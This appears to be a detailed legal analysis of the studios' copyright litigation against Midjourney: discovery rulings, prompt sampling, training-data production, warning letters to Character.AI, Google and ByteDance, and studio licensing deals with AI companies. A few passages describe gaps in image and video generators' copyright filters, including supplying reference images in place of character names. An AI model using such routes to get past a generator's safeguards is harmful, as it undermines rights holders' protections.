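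Both sides had finished their written arguments by 23 July, according to Mealey's. A district judge normally overturns a magistrate judge's discovery ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Midjourney began at a disadvantage. But at the hearing on 17 August, Kronstadt questioned the limits. According to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026), he suggested that the studios' use of copyrighted works could be relevant to licensing markets and the fair use defence.

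Midjourney's best argument is probably the one about licensing. The company says that no real market exists for the data needed to train a modern generator, so the studios can't have lost licence fees. If a studio paid photographers for pictures to train an internal tool, that would be evidence of such a market. If it took the pictures from the internet for free, Midjourney could argue that even Hollywood doesn't pay for training data. Either fact would be relevant whether or not the public ever sees the tool's output, which undermines Richlin's use of that as the dividing line. Kronstadt's decision does not appear to have been reported.

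### The prompts the studios' lawyers did not use

Midjourney also asked for every prompt the studios' lawyers had typed into its service while preparing the complaints. The studios agreed to disclose the prompts that produced the pictures they had shown the court, along with the other pictures generated at the same time. Richlin let them withhold the rest.

Richlin relied on the work product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. The protection is strongest for anything that reveals a lawyer's thinking, and Richlin held that abandoned prompts do, because they show what the lawyers tried and what they decided not to use. Midjourney replied that the lawyers had given up any protection by typing the prompts into its own service, whose terms make prompts and pictures public by default. Richlin disagreed. He held that lawyers lose the protection when they do something inconsistent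 with the adversary system, and that investigating a product before suing over it doesn't meet that test.

Tushnet objects that the ruling keeps the court from seeing how hard it was to get an infringing picture. If 40 attempts at Elsa failed before one succeeded, a court might view Midjourney's safeguards more favorably, or at least doubt that the service normally produced infringing pictures. She fears the ruling puts such evidence out of reach in fair use disputes, which she calls "directionally wrong". Another magistrate judge found such statistics relevant in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney’s motion to compel discovery* (2026) pointed out.

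The objection is sound in principle, but the ruling may do little harm in this case. The studios have to disclose prompts such as "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX", and Midjourney is free to search its own records for the account that submitted them and see what else that account requested. Subscribers' records are also a better guide to how the service behaves in ordinary use. Richlin called the lawyers' unused attempts "infinitesimal" compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts in the case.

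### Sampling the subscribers' prompts

Nobody could review tens of millions of prompts one by one, so the two sides agreed to use random samples. Richlin approved an order on 10 August 2026 for pictures that subscribers had made privately, in what Midjourney calls stealth mode, and another on 12 August for public ones. The discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger explains the method in the podcast episode *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*.

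The studios and Midjourney first sorted the characters into "buckets", each with keywords for one character or a group of related characters. Midjourney then does the following for each bucket, separately for private and public material:

1. It searches its database for every matching "job", its name for a stored request and the pictures or videos that came back. Two jobs with identical wording count as two.
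2. It runs each job's identification code through a hash function, a formula that turns the code into a random-looking string. The same code always gives the same string, but nobody can predict the string without running the formula.
3. It sorts the strings and hands over the 385 jobs whose strings come first. If a bucket has fewer than 385 jobs, it hands over all of them.
4. It gives the studios a list of every matching code and its string, so that they can repeat the sorting and confirm that it didn't pick convenient jobs.

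The number 385 comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage from a random sample:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here e is the margin of error, which the parties set at five percentage points, or 0.05, and z is 1.96, which corresponds to 95% confidence. The true percentage, p, is unknown, so statisticians use 0.5, which gives the largest sample size. The required sample is 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or 384.16, which rounds up to 385 jobs. The size of the bucket hardly affects this number once it holds many thousands of jobs.

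Suppose 70% of the sampled jobs in the Darth Vader bucket show Darth Vader. The studios' experts could say, with 95% confidence, that he appears in 65% to 75% of all jobs in that bucket. If the bucket held 50 million jobs, he would appear in 35 million of them, give or take 2.5 million. Midjourney has agreed not to argue that the samples are unrepresentative, but it can still dispute whether any picture infringes.

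The method is much less precise for rare events. If four of the 385 jobs showed Vader, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.6%, or roughly 30,000 to 260,000 jobs in a bucket of ten million.

The samples will show how often an ordinary request succeeds, which should help answer the question Tushnet raised, at least for prompts that name a character. Midjourney must also disclose the code of any earlier job a subscriber was building on, and Twigger thinks this is how the parties dealt with the number of attempts. But a keyword search would probably miss most prompts like "screencap", which name no character, so the studios would have to find those some other way.

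Other fields in the records are relevant to secondary liability. They show whether Midjourney's systems flagged, hid or moderated a job, and which keywords triggered this. If the software regularly detected Batman but still let the picture through, the studios would have good evidence that Midjourney could control the infringement. The records also show each subscriber's plan. For public jobs, Midjourney has to report the prompts and these details for every match, not only for the sample, so the studios can see whether people on expensive plans asked for the characters especially often.

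The samples may also help Midjourney, whose experts can now search them for fan art and commentary that might be fair use. A picture alone won't always show whether its use is fair, since the same portrait of Superman could end up on a child's bedroom wall or on a T-shirt for sale. Tens of millions of prompts may also be a small share of Midjourney's total, which would fit its claim that most of its users' pictures have nothing to do with the studios.

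Statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, not the number of pictures, so the totals won't multiply them. A high total could still persuade a jury to choose an amount near the top of the range, or support a claim to more of Midjourney's profits.

In the New York lawsuits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs won access to 20 million chat logs, far more material than the studios will get from these samples. But, as Twigger notes, those plaintiffs have no comparable way to check how OpenAI chose the logs.

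### The training data

On 29 September 2026 Richlin approved an agreement under which Midjourney must hand over the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. According to PayAuthors, Midjourney has to identify everywhere it stores the data and copy all of it, with captions and other details, to cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts. Midjourney won't have access to that storage, so it can't see what the experts search for. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person under oath. The two sides share the costs.

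The artists suing Midjourney in San Francisco asked for all its datasets. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025), the magistrate judge limited them to data from LAION, an organisation that published huge lists of links to captioned pictures. Bloomberg Law's *Midjourney May Withhold Some Datasets Used to Train AI* (2025) reported that she considered only that data relevant to the artists' claims, and the rest out of proportion to the needs of the case. The studios' training claim isn't tied to one source, so they can more easily justify asking for all the datasets.

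The September agreement goes back to a choice Midjourney made in November 2025. Court rules let a company answer a written question by handing over its records if finding the answer would be about equally hard for either side. Midjourney did this, so the studios' experts now have to search billions of pictures themselves. They can start with captions that mention Darth Vader. They can also use any embedding vectors (lists of numbers that represent pictures) that Midjourney kept. Similar pictures have similar vectors, so the experts could convert a frame from *Star Wars* with the same software that produced the vectors and look for close matches, even among pictures with no useful caption.

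An output showing Darth Vader suggests that Midjourney trained on pictures of him, but it doesn't show which ones. They could have been film frames, posters, photographs of toys or drawings by fans. The training data should show which pictures Midjourney used, and that could affect damages. If the data included frames from all 12 works the studios list for Vader, the studios could show that Midjourney had copied each of them, not only the 1977 film, regardless of what its generator later produced. The studios could also find works in the data that they hadn't listed, including ones whose characters rarely appear in subscribers' images.

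The data may also show how Midjourney obtained and used the pictures:

- **Source.** Web addresses or file details could reveal whether it took frames from official trailers or from pirated copies of films. In the *Bartz* case, the judge treated pirated books differently from purchased ones.
- **Selection.** Many duplicates of the studios' pictures, or a separate collection of film stills, would suggest that Midjourney wanted its model to draw the characters well. That would weaken its fair use defence, and its claim that it merely runs an automatic system.
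- **Timing.** Version 8 came out after the studios sued. If Midjourney trained it on the same films again, the studios would have strong evidence of willfulness. If Midjourney had removed them, it would have shown that removal was possible.

The agreement doesn't cover the first three versions of the image model. Midjourney may also have downloaded pictures and deleted them before training. Those copies could infringe too, but they wouldn't be in the datasets. Examining the data won't settle whether the training was fair use, since Midjourney already admits to copying billions of pictures and says it was entitled to. If the experts find nothing from a listed film, Midjourney can ask the court to reject the training claim for that film, although it could still be liable for pictures of the film's characters.

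## Warning letters and the agreement with ByteDance

Disney has accused at least four other AI companies of copyright infringement without suing them: Character.AI, Google, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Character.AI removed Disney characters the month it was accused, and Google blocked many of them within about two months. Four more studios and the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the major US studios' trade body, also wrote to ByteDance about its video generator Seedance 2.0. On 17 August 2026 the MPA and ByteDance announced an agreement on safeguards. Neither has published the safeguards or mentioned any payment to the studios.

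### What a warning letter does in law

A cease-and-desist letter is a private demand to stop doing something the sender considers illegal, usually with a threat to sue. The recipient can ignore it, because only a court can order anyone to stop. But the sender can later cite the letter in court, as Android Authority's *Disney tells Google to stop using its characters in AI images* (2025) noted.

The sender of a warning letter would mainly cite it to show willfulness, which raises the maximum statutory damages. But in *Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that someone who continues after a warning is not a willful infringer if they reasonably and honestly believe they aren't infringing. An AI company could claim such a belief about training, given the two San Francisco rulings on language models, but the claim would be less convincing for pictures of Darth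 Vader sold to subscribers.

A letter also puts the recipient on notice that a lawsuit may follow. The recipient must then keep relevant records, and a court can penalise it for deleting them. A company that stores material uploaded by users, as YouTube does, has a further reason to respond. US law protects it from damages for that material only if, among other conditions, it acts promptly on proper takedown notices. This protection probably doesn't cover images made by the company's own generator.

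Sending a warning letter also carries a risk, because a company threatened with a lawsuit can often sue first and ask a court it prefers to declare that it hasn't infringed. None of the four companies is known to have done this.

### Disney's letters to Character.AI, Google and Meta

Character.AI lets people chat with invented or famous characters created by other users. Disney wrote to the company in the second half of September 2025, days after suing MiniMax. It objected to chatbots that impersonated characters from Disney films, Pixar, *Star Wars* and Marvel, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Disney relied on copyright law, as in the lawsuits, but also on trademark law. It argued that users, including children, would wrongly believe it had approved the chatbots, according to MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025). It also cited a report by the campaign groups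 ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, which had found chatbots on the service engaging in "grooming and sexual exploitation" with accounts registered to children.

Character.AI replied that rights holders decide how people may use their characters, and that it had removed Disney's. But Synnistry's *What Disney’s Cease and Desist Means for Character.AI* reported that Hannah Montana and Percy Jackson were still there in early October. Removing characters was still easier for Character.AI than for a company that runs an image generator, because Character.AI could search for a chatbot by name and delete it.

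In October 2026, *Disney Wants Character.AI’s Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) cited a *Wired* report that Disney had asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy, which would let Disney buy the company's safety tools and other intellectual property without taking on the lawsuits over harm to children. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy that month.

David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer against Midjourney, wrote to Google for Disney on 10 December 2025. He accused Google of training its models on Disney's works and of spreading infringing material through products such as YouTube, according to Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement*. He added that Disney had complained for months and that Google had refused to add filters its competitors already used. In a passage quoted by 9to5Google, Disney told Google to stop copying, displaying and distributing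 its characters. Disney also told Google to stop training on its works.

Google answered that it trains on public data from the open web and gives copyright owners two tools, Google-Extended and Content ID. Neither would have stopped its chatbot Gemini from drawing Elsa. Google-Extended lets a website's owner keep the site out of AI training, but Disney doesn't control the many other sites that show its characters. Content ID looks for copyrighted material in videos that people upload to YouTube.

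Google first removed dozens of AI videos of Disney characters from YouTube within days, according to Engadget's *Google pulls AI-generated videos of Disney characters from YouTube*. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reports that Gemini still drew Disney characters for the site on 13 and 23 December. By February 2026 Gemini was refusing to draw them, citing "concerns from third-party content providers", but it still drew Shrek, who belongs to Universal. Google therefore seems to have blocked characters whose owner had complained, rather than famous characters in general.

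The block on Disney's characters had gaps as well. Haughton's *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise* reports that Gemini refused requests for Elsa, Darth Vader and Spider-Man but produced pictures of Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck. The 1928 versions of Mickey and Minnie are in the public domain in the United States, but Donald first appeared in 1934 and is still protected, so expired copyright can't fully explain the gaps. Google is also not known to have changed what it trains on, so Disney appears to have won only part of what it asked for.

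Android Authority also named Meta among the companies Disney had targeted. Neither Disney nor Meta appears to have made public what Disney demanded or how Meta responded.

### The dispute over Seedance 2.0

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026 as a limited test in China, according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026). Clips spread abroad within days, and the best known showed Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Copyright doesn't protect an actor's face, so the studios had a stronger complaint about clips with characters from Marvel and *Star Wars*.

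Disney sent the first letter, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). It accused ByteDance of keeping a pirate library of Disney's characters, which Disney's lawyers called a "smash-and-grab", according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026). Paramount, Warner Bros., Netflix and Sony also sent letters. Warner Bros. complained of a familiar pattern in which AI companies use famous characters to attract attention and add safeguards only when lawyers get involved.

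On 15 February ByteDance said that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorised use "by users". It gave no details.

The MPA sent its own letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. Universal is an MPA member, though it was not among the five studios Axios listed. The MPA told John Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel and a former general counsel of Warner Bros., that it needed "far more than general statements" and gave him until 27 February to confirm in writing what specific steps ByteDance had taken.

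The MPA also rejected the suggestion that users were to blame. According to The Decoder, the MPA argued that ByteDance had trained the model on the studios' works without permission, released it without safeguards, and itself reproduced and distributed the results. The studios make much the same argument against Midjourney and MiniMax in court.

ByteDance also faced pressure from governments. Japan opened an investigation into clips that resembled anime characters. In March, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch called ByteDance's promises "a delay tactic" and told it to shut down Seedance 2.0, according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, from Blackburn's office. ByteDance instead added the model to its video editor, CapCut, with some safeguards. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, it was unclear whether the safeguards also applied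 when people used the model through other companies' software.

### What the MPA and ByteDance agreed

The agreement of 17 August 2026 is a memorandum of understanding, which records what two sides intend to do. Such documents are often not enforceable as contracts, and outsiders can't tell whether this one is without seeing the text. The agreement covers ByteDance's video and image models, including Seedance and the image generator Seedream. The services named are TikTok, the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States, CapCut and ByteDance's AI design app Dreamina.

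The two sides agreed to maintain "strong guardrails" on these models and to keep working together as the technology changes, according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). They presented the newest models, Seedream 5.0 Pro and Seedance 2.5, as evidence of progress. But Knapp (2026) pointed out in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that they shared no specifics. They have not said which characters ByteDance blocks, how often a filter may fail, or who checks.

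The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* stressed that the agreement is not a licence and that it addresses the complaint about outputs far more than the complaint about training. ByteDance has not publicly agreed to remove the studios' works from its training data or to pay for having used them.

The studios also don't appear to have given up their right to sue. The MPA doesn't own the films, so it couldn't normally waive its members' claims without their authority, and nobody has announced a waiver. US law gives a copyright owner at least three years to sue, so claims over the first Seedance 2.0 clips should last until February 2029.

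Disney and Universal want a judge to order Midjourney to run its service with adequate safeguards, and ByteDance has promised something close to that. A court order would give the studios more power. A judge could fine Midjourney for contempt if it broke the order, but if ByteDance loosens its filters, the studios may first have to file a new lawsuit.

### Whether Seedance's output changed

TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reports that the MPA credits ByteDance with acting on its feedback and adding new safeguards. This praise is somewhat credible because the MPA had called the earlier model a machine for infringement six months before. But the MPA has an interest in presenting its agreement as a success.

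Research that Deadline reported in August provides more independent evidence. It indicated that Seedance 2.5 was blocking attempts to copy Hollywood material, according to WorldPing's brief *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*. The Russian site PlayGround.ru carried the same news in *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* on 12 August, five days before the agreement, so ByteDance had made at least some of the changes before it signed. Neither summary gives a success rate or explains how the researchers tested the model.

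The improvement was incomplete. In VN.ai's October test, Seedance 2.5 still produced a protected character without being given its name. The two results are compatible, because a filter that blocks names can miss descriptions.

Seedance 2.5 also gives users more ways around a filter on prompts. ByteDance announced in *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) that a user can supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references for a single video. A user could upload a picture of Elsa and write only "make her sing", so ByteDance has to check the uploads or the finished video too.

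### Why ByteDance got an agreement and not a lawsuit

Neither side has explained this publicly, so the reasons have to be inferred from how the studios treated each company.

| Company | Known warnings | Response | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Disney, November 2024; Universal, May 2025 | One reply to Disney, none to Universal | Sued from June 2025 |
| MiniMax | The studios, before suing | Carried on, according to the studios | Sued in September 2025 |
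| Character.AI | Disney, September 2025 | Removed most of the characters the same month | No known suit by Disney |
| Google | Disney, December 2025, after months of talks | Removed videos within days and blocked many characters by February 2026 | No known suit by Disney |
| ByteDance | Five studios and the MPA, February 2026 | Promised safeguards within days, then held talks | Agreement in August 2026 |

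The companies' responses fit the results best. ByteDance negotiated, while Midjourney stopped answering. The studios were not simply more patient with ByteDance, because Disney waited seven months after its first letter before suing Midjourney, slightly longer than the MPA's talks with ByteDance lasted. But five cases are too few to prove a rule, and the studios were not consistent. Google was still producing Disney characters after months of complaints, whereas Universal gave Midjourney only twelve days.

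The Next Web suggests that the studios negotiated because the outcome of suing a company beyond easy reach of US courts was uncertain. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the MiniMax suit. Judge Blumenfeld kept SXJT in the case largely because of a US trademark application, and ByteDance has far stronger ties to the United States. Those ties probably made ByteDance more willing to compromise, since a US injunction could have disrupted CapCut and TikTok's AI features.

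The studios had a different legal reason to wait. When they first complained, Seedance 2.0 was available only as a test in China, and US copyright law generally doesn't cover copies made abroad. MiniMax was already selling subscriptions to Americans when the studios sued it.

The companies' size may also have played a part. ByteDance and Google can afford a long defence. The studios also advertise their films on TikTok and YouTube, so a lawsuit would have strained a business relationship that they didn't have with Midjourney. But Character.AI was much smaller, and Disney did not sue it either once it removed the characters.

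Timing probably helped ByteDance too. By February 2026 the studios already had cases pending on the main legal questions, and another lawsuit would have added cost and might not have produced an earlier ruling. During the talks, two court decisions gave each side a reason to settle. The Supreme Court's *Cox* decision in March weakened the claim that an AI company is liable for what its users make. In May Blumenfeld let the whole MiniMax suit proceed, which suggested a similar complaint against ByteDance would also survive.

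## Licensing deals between studios and AI companies

ByteDance agreed to restrict what its generators show but got no licence in return. Disney and a few other media companies have licensed their characters, films or news reports to AI companies. The largest deal, between Disney and OpenAI, collapsed in March 2026 before any money was paid. These deals are relevant to the lawsuits because a studio that can sell licences to AI companies may lose licensing income when Midjourney uses the same material without paying.

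### Three kinds of deal

A character licence lets an AI company's customers generate pictures or videos of a studio's characters. A training licence lets an AI company copy a studio's works to train a model that it offers to the public. In a third kind of deal, an AI company trains or adjusts a private model on the studio's works for use only by the studio's own staff. The studio is usually the customer in this kind of deal, so it may receive no licence fees.

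A company may need both a character licence and a training licence, because permission to show Elsa to subscribers does not in itself cover copying *Frozen* into a training set.

| Companies | Announced or reported | Kind | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lionsgate and Runway | September 2024 | Private model | AI-made shorts planned |
| Disney and OpenAI | December 2025 | Character licence | Ended in March 2026, never finalised |
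| A24 and Google | June 2026 | Investment and joint research, closest to a private model | No end announced |
| Disney and TikTok | August 2026 | None of the three, since fans reuse existing Disney material | US pilot planned |
| Google with Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery | September 2026 | Training and character licences | No agreement known |
| CNN and Google | October 2026 | Training licence for CNN's content | Agreed |
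| Disney and Adobe | November 2026 | Private models | In use for theme park design |

### Disney's agreement with OpenAI

When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in autumn 2025, it planned to let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owners opted out. Axios reported that OpenAI quickly switched to an opt-in policy after a backlash in Hollywood. The original policy required owners to object, although copyright law normally requires anyone who wants to use a character to ask permission. The switch applied to Sora's output and left open the question of what OpenAI could train on.

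Disney announced a three-year licensing deal with OpenAI on 11 December 2025, the day after its lawyer wrote to Google. The licence covers short videos featuring more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars*, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings. Users of ChatGPT Images, OpenAI's image generator, would also be able to use the characters. Disney planned to stream a selection of the videos on Disney+. The announcement does not mention permission to train AI models on Disney's work, so the deal is best classed as a character licence.

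The licence excluded actors' likenesses and voices, which explains why the announcement referred to "animated, masked and creature characters". It covered masked characters such as Darth Vader and the Stormtroopers, but Disney offered Luke Skywalker and Han Solo only in animated or illustrated versions because they have actors' faces. Owning a film's copyright does not generally entitle a studio to license an actor's face for new videos. The exclusion did not satisfy Hollywood's unions, according to Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere After Pulling* (2026).

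Most of the announced money would have gone to OpenAI. Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI shares and become a major customer, using OpenAI's models for new products and ChatGPT for its employees. In return, it would also get warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in warrants, with no cash licence fee.

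OpenAI also promised age-appropriate policies and controls against illegal or harmful videos, which would have governed how people used the characters. The safeguards that Disney and Universal want a judge to impose on Midjourney would instead keep the characters out of its output.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it was closing Sora and winding down its partnership with Disney. It wanted to move people and computing power to business tools, coding products and longer-term work such as robotics, according to Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership*. Observers also pointed to the cost of generating video, unresolved copyright problems and the difficulty of making money from it. Disney was reportedly taken by surprise, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown and $1B Disney*,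 a law firm's summary of an interview with one of its lawyers.

Disney said in its December announcement that the deal still needed final contracts and board approvals. The companies never finalised it, and the law firm and Cartoon Brew both say no money changed hands. The licence also covered ChatGPT Images, so Sora's closure doesn't fully explain why all of it ended. OpenAI may have had little use for the characters without a video service, or Disney may not have wanted a smaller deal.

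Disney said it would keep looking for AI partners that respect intellectual property, but its next project with fans did not use an AI generator. Under an August agreement, TikTok creators get material from hundreds of Disney films and series to make short videos, some of which Disney+ will carry (Lang, 2026, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*). The financial terms are not public. Disney has also hired the former chief executive of Character.AI, which it had accused of infringement a year earlier, as its first chief technology officer. It committed about $180 million to recruiting other people from that company (Lang, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art*). Disney may therefore be planning to build its own AI service for fans.

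### Google's offers to the studios

AI developers had approached Hollywood studios by 2024. TechCentral reported that Warner Bros. Discovery was willing to license some programmes for training that year, but only from specific divisions, while Disney and Netflix refused and preferred other kinds of collaboration.

In September 2026 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Google had approached Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery about training its models on their libraries, and was prepared to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. According to MediaPost's summary of the report, Google could pay a company such as Disney about $40 million for the right to generate AI content from one character, and a deal for many characters could run into billions. At that rate, the 200 characters Disney offered OpenAI would cost $8 billion, though few of them are worth as much as Darth Vader and Google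 would presumably want a discount for licensing so many.

YouTube, which Google owns, also reportedly asked some companies to waive their right to sue. Such a waiver could be worth a great deal to Google, since Disney had already accused it of training on Disney's works without permission. A waiver would also make the price of a deal harder to interpret. If Google paid a studio $500 million for a licence and a waiver, part of the money would pay for future use and part would settle claims over past use. The Federal Rules of Evidence generally bar a party from using a settlement offer to prove that a disputed claim is valid or what it is worth. Midjourney could therefore try to keep such a deal out of the case, or at least argue that it shows the price of avoiding a lawsuit.

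None of the three studios is known to have accepted. But in October 2026 CNN, which is owned by Warner Bros. Discovery and is not a plaintiff, said Google would pay for access to its content to train AI (Keys, 2026, *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*). That fits Warner Bros. Discovery's openness in 2024 to licensing by division. The deal is good evidence that Google will pay to train on a media company's work, but Google may value news reports for being current and accurate, which Midjourney doesn't need for pictures of *Looney Tunes* characters such as Bugs Bunny.

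Google has also invested about $75 million in A24, the independent studio behind *Backrooms*, as part of a research partnership with Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. *Google invests $75 million in A24 as DeepMind launches AI filmmaking research* (Constantin, 2026) describes an investment and joint research, not a licence to A24's films.

### Models for a studio's own staff

Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, made the first prominent deal for a private model. In September 2024 it agreed to let Runway, which the artists in *Andersen* are suing, train a custom video model on its film and television library for the studio's filmmakers to use. Two years later the deal had produced nothing concrete, though the companies said they were working on AI-generated shorts. The trade publication TheWrap reported in 2025 that Lionsgate's library had proved too small to build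 a model, and quoted a source who thought even Disney's library would be too small.

If that is right, it helps Midjourney, because a company that needs billions of pictures would need licences from a vast number of owners, and a deal with one studio would cover only a small share of those pictures. The studios could answer that Midjourney needs their permission only for their own works and can leave those works out if it doesn't want to pay.

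Disney announced its partnership with Adobe on 9 November 2026. Adobe's Firefly Foundry service customises a model with a client's own material. Adobe (2026) describes models that use Disney's character attributes, settings and visual styles. Disney's theme park designers are experimenting with one such model that turns rough sketches into finished concept art. The companies next plan custom models for post-production and visual effects at the film studios, and will look for uses at ESPN, Disney's sports network. *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that Disney will work with Adobe on "human-centered and artist-led" models.

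The studios can use the Adobe partnership to show that a company can build a useful image model with the owner's consent. It doesn't show that an outside company will pay Disney to train on its films, because Adobe is supplying the technology and Disney is using it. Adobe says it trained its general Firefly models on licensed and public-domain pictures, which makes it harder for Midjourney to claim that no real market exists for the data a modern generator needs. However, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the pictures used to train an early Firefly model were AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney.

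Under Magistrate Judge Richlin's ruling, Midjourney could probably get documents about Disney's use of Adobe's models for effects in finished films, but not about their use for theme park sketches.

### How the studios can use the deals in court

The fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for a work, includes harm to licences the owner could sell. The studios' argument has four steps:

1. A market need not exist yet, but it can't be purely imaginary. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York counted markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".
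2. OpenAI agreed in principle to license Disney's characters, Google has reportedly offered to, and CNN has sold permission to train.
3. Midjourney provides the same pictures, or does the same kind of training, without paying.
4. If every AI company could do that lawfully, none would have much reason to buy a licence.

In *Texaco*, a scientist at the oil company photocopied eight articles from a scientific journal for his files. Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a central office, so the majority counted the lost fees as harm. The majority might have decided differently if Texaco had lacked a practical way to pay.

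The Ninth Circuit has accepted a similar argument about characters and stories. *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020) concerned an unlicensed book that combined Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with *Star Trek*. The owner had already licensed other books based on the same title, and the court held that the unlicensed one threatened that market. It also held that the defendant must prove there was no market harm. Midjourney therefore can't win the market-harm factor just by pointing out that the studios haven't identified a lost customer, though the studios would be unwise to go to trial without evidence of one.

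The argument is strongest for outputs. Studios licensed characters for toys, clothes and posters long before image generators existed, so licensing them for AI-generated pictures extends an old business. The OpenAI deal also covers much the same product that Midjourney sells, short videos and pictures of famous characters made from a subscriber's prompt. If anyone can generate pictures of Yoda with Midjourney for $10 a month, another AI company has less reason to pay Disney for a licence to use the character.

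The studios have less evidence of licensing deals for AI training. Disney's announcement with OpenAI doesn't mention training, the Adobe and Runway models are for the studios' own use, and the Google talks have produced no known agreement with the three studios. The remaining examples are CNN's deal and similar ones by newspapers and other publishers.

### The circularity objection

Midjourney can reply that this argument is circular, because the company owes a fee for training only if the training isn't fair use. The studios' reasoning would defeat every fair use defence, since an owner can always say that the defendant might have paid. For example, a film company could offer licences for hostile reviews, then claim lost fees from critics who quoted its films without one.

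Judge Dennis Jacobs raised this objection in his dissent in *Texaco*, writing that a market for photocopying licences would not fully form unless courts first rejected the fair use defence. The majority answered that the reasoning is circular only if the chance to pay decides the case by itself. A judge can weigh that chance alongside other factors, and find a use less fair when the user could easily have bought permission.

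Courts have since held that a copyright owner can't take over a transformative market by offering licences for it. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had reproduced concert posters at a small size in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. It had failed to agree a fee with the posters' owner and had paid other owners for their pictures. The federal appeals court in New York still found fair use, because the book's use of the posters was transformative. The Ninth Circuit adopted the same principle in *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), a case about a school choir.

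Judges have disagreed about how this applies to AI training:

- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria refused to count lost training fees, because he had found the training transformative and counting them would favour the owner in every case. It made no difference that Meta had considered buying licences for books.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle the authors to it.
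- In the ROSS case, Judge Bibas counted the effect on a potential market for training data, even though Thomson Reuters had not shown that it sold any. He had already found that ROSS's use was not transformative.
- The US Copyright Office took a middle position in its May 2025 report. It said unlicensed training should count against the developer where licences are available or feasible, but that there is no market to harm where the obstacles to licensing can't be overcome.

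The rulings can be reconciled because, in each, the judge's view of lost fees followed his view of whether the use was transformative. If Judge Kronstadt finds Midjourney's training highly transformative, *Tresóna* makes it hard for the studios to rely on the Google talks or the CNN deal, however much money is involved. If he finds that the training served much the same purpose as the studios' own pictures, the deals become evidence of real harm. The deals alone are unlikely to win the studios' training claim.

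The circularity objection is much weaker against the claim over outputs. Under *Warhol*, most of Midjourney's pictures of Yoda probably have no new purpose, so *Tresóna* doesn't protect them. The studios also don't need a new AI market to show harm, since they already license the characters for merchandise. But a political cartoon of Darth Vader wouldn't become infringing just because Disney started selling licences for such cartoons.

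Another court may rule on training fees before Kronstadt does. *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* (Fischer, 2026) reported on 3 November that Hollywood had sided with *The New York Times* in its copyright suit, which has become a proxy fight for creative industries beyond journalism. That case is in New York, where both *Texaco* and *Bill Graham* bind the judge. The newspaper has also sold Amazon a licence that includes AI training, so it has firmer evidence of a market than the studios do.

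### Whether the end of the OpenAI deal weakens the argument

In *Harper & Row v. The Nation* (1985), the evidence of a lost licence was convincing because the Supreme Court could trace a specific loss to a specific act of copying. *Time* magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print extracts from former president Gerald Ford's memoirs. After *The Nation* published the key passages first, from a leaked manuscript, *Time* cancelled the deal and refused to pay the remaining $12,500.

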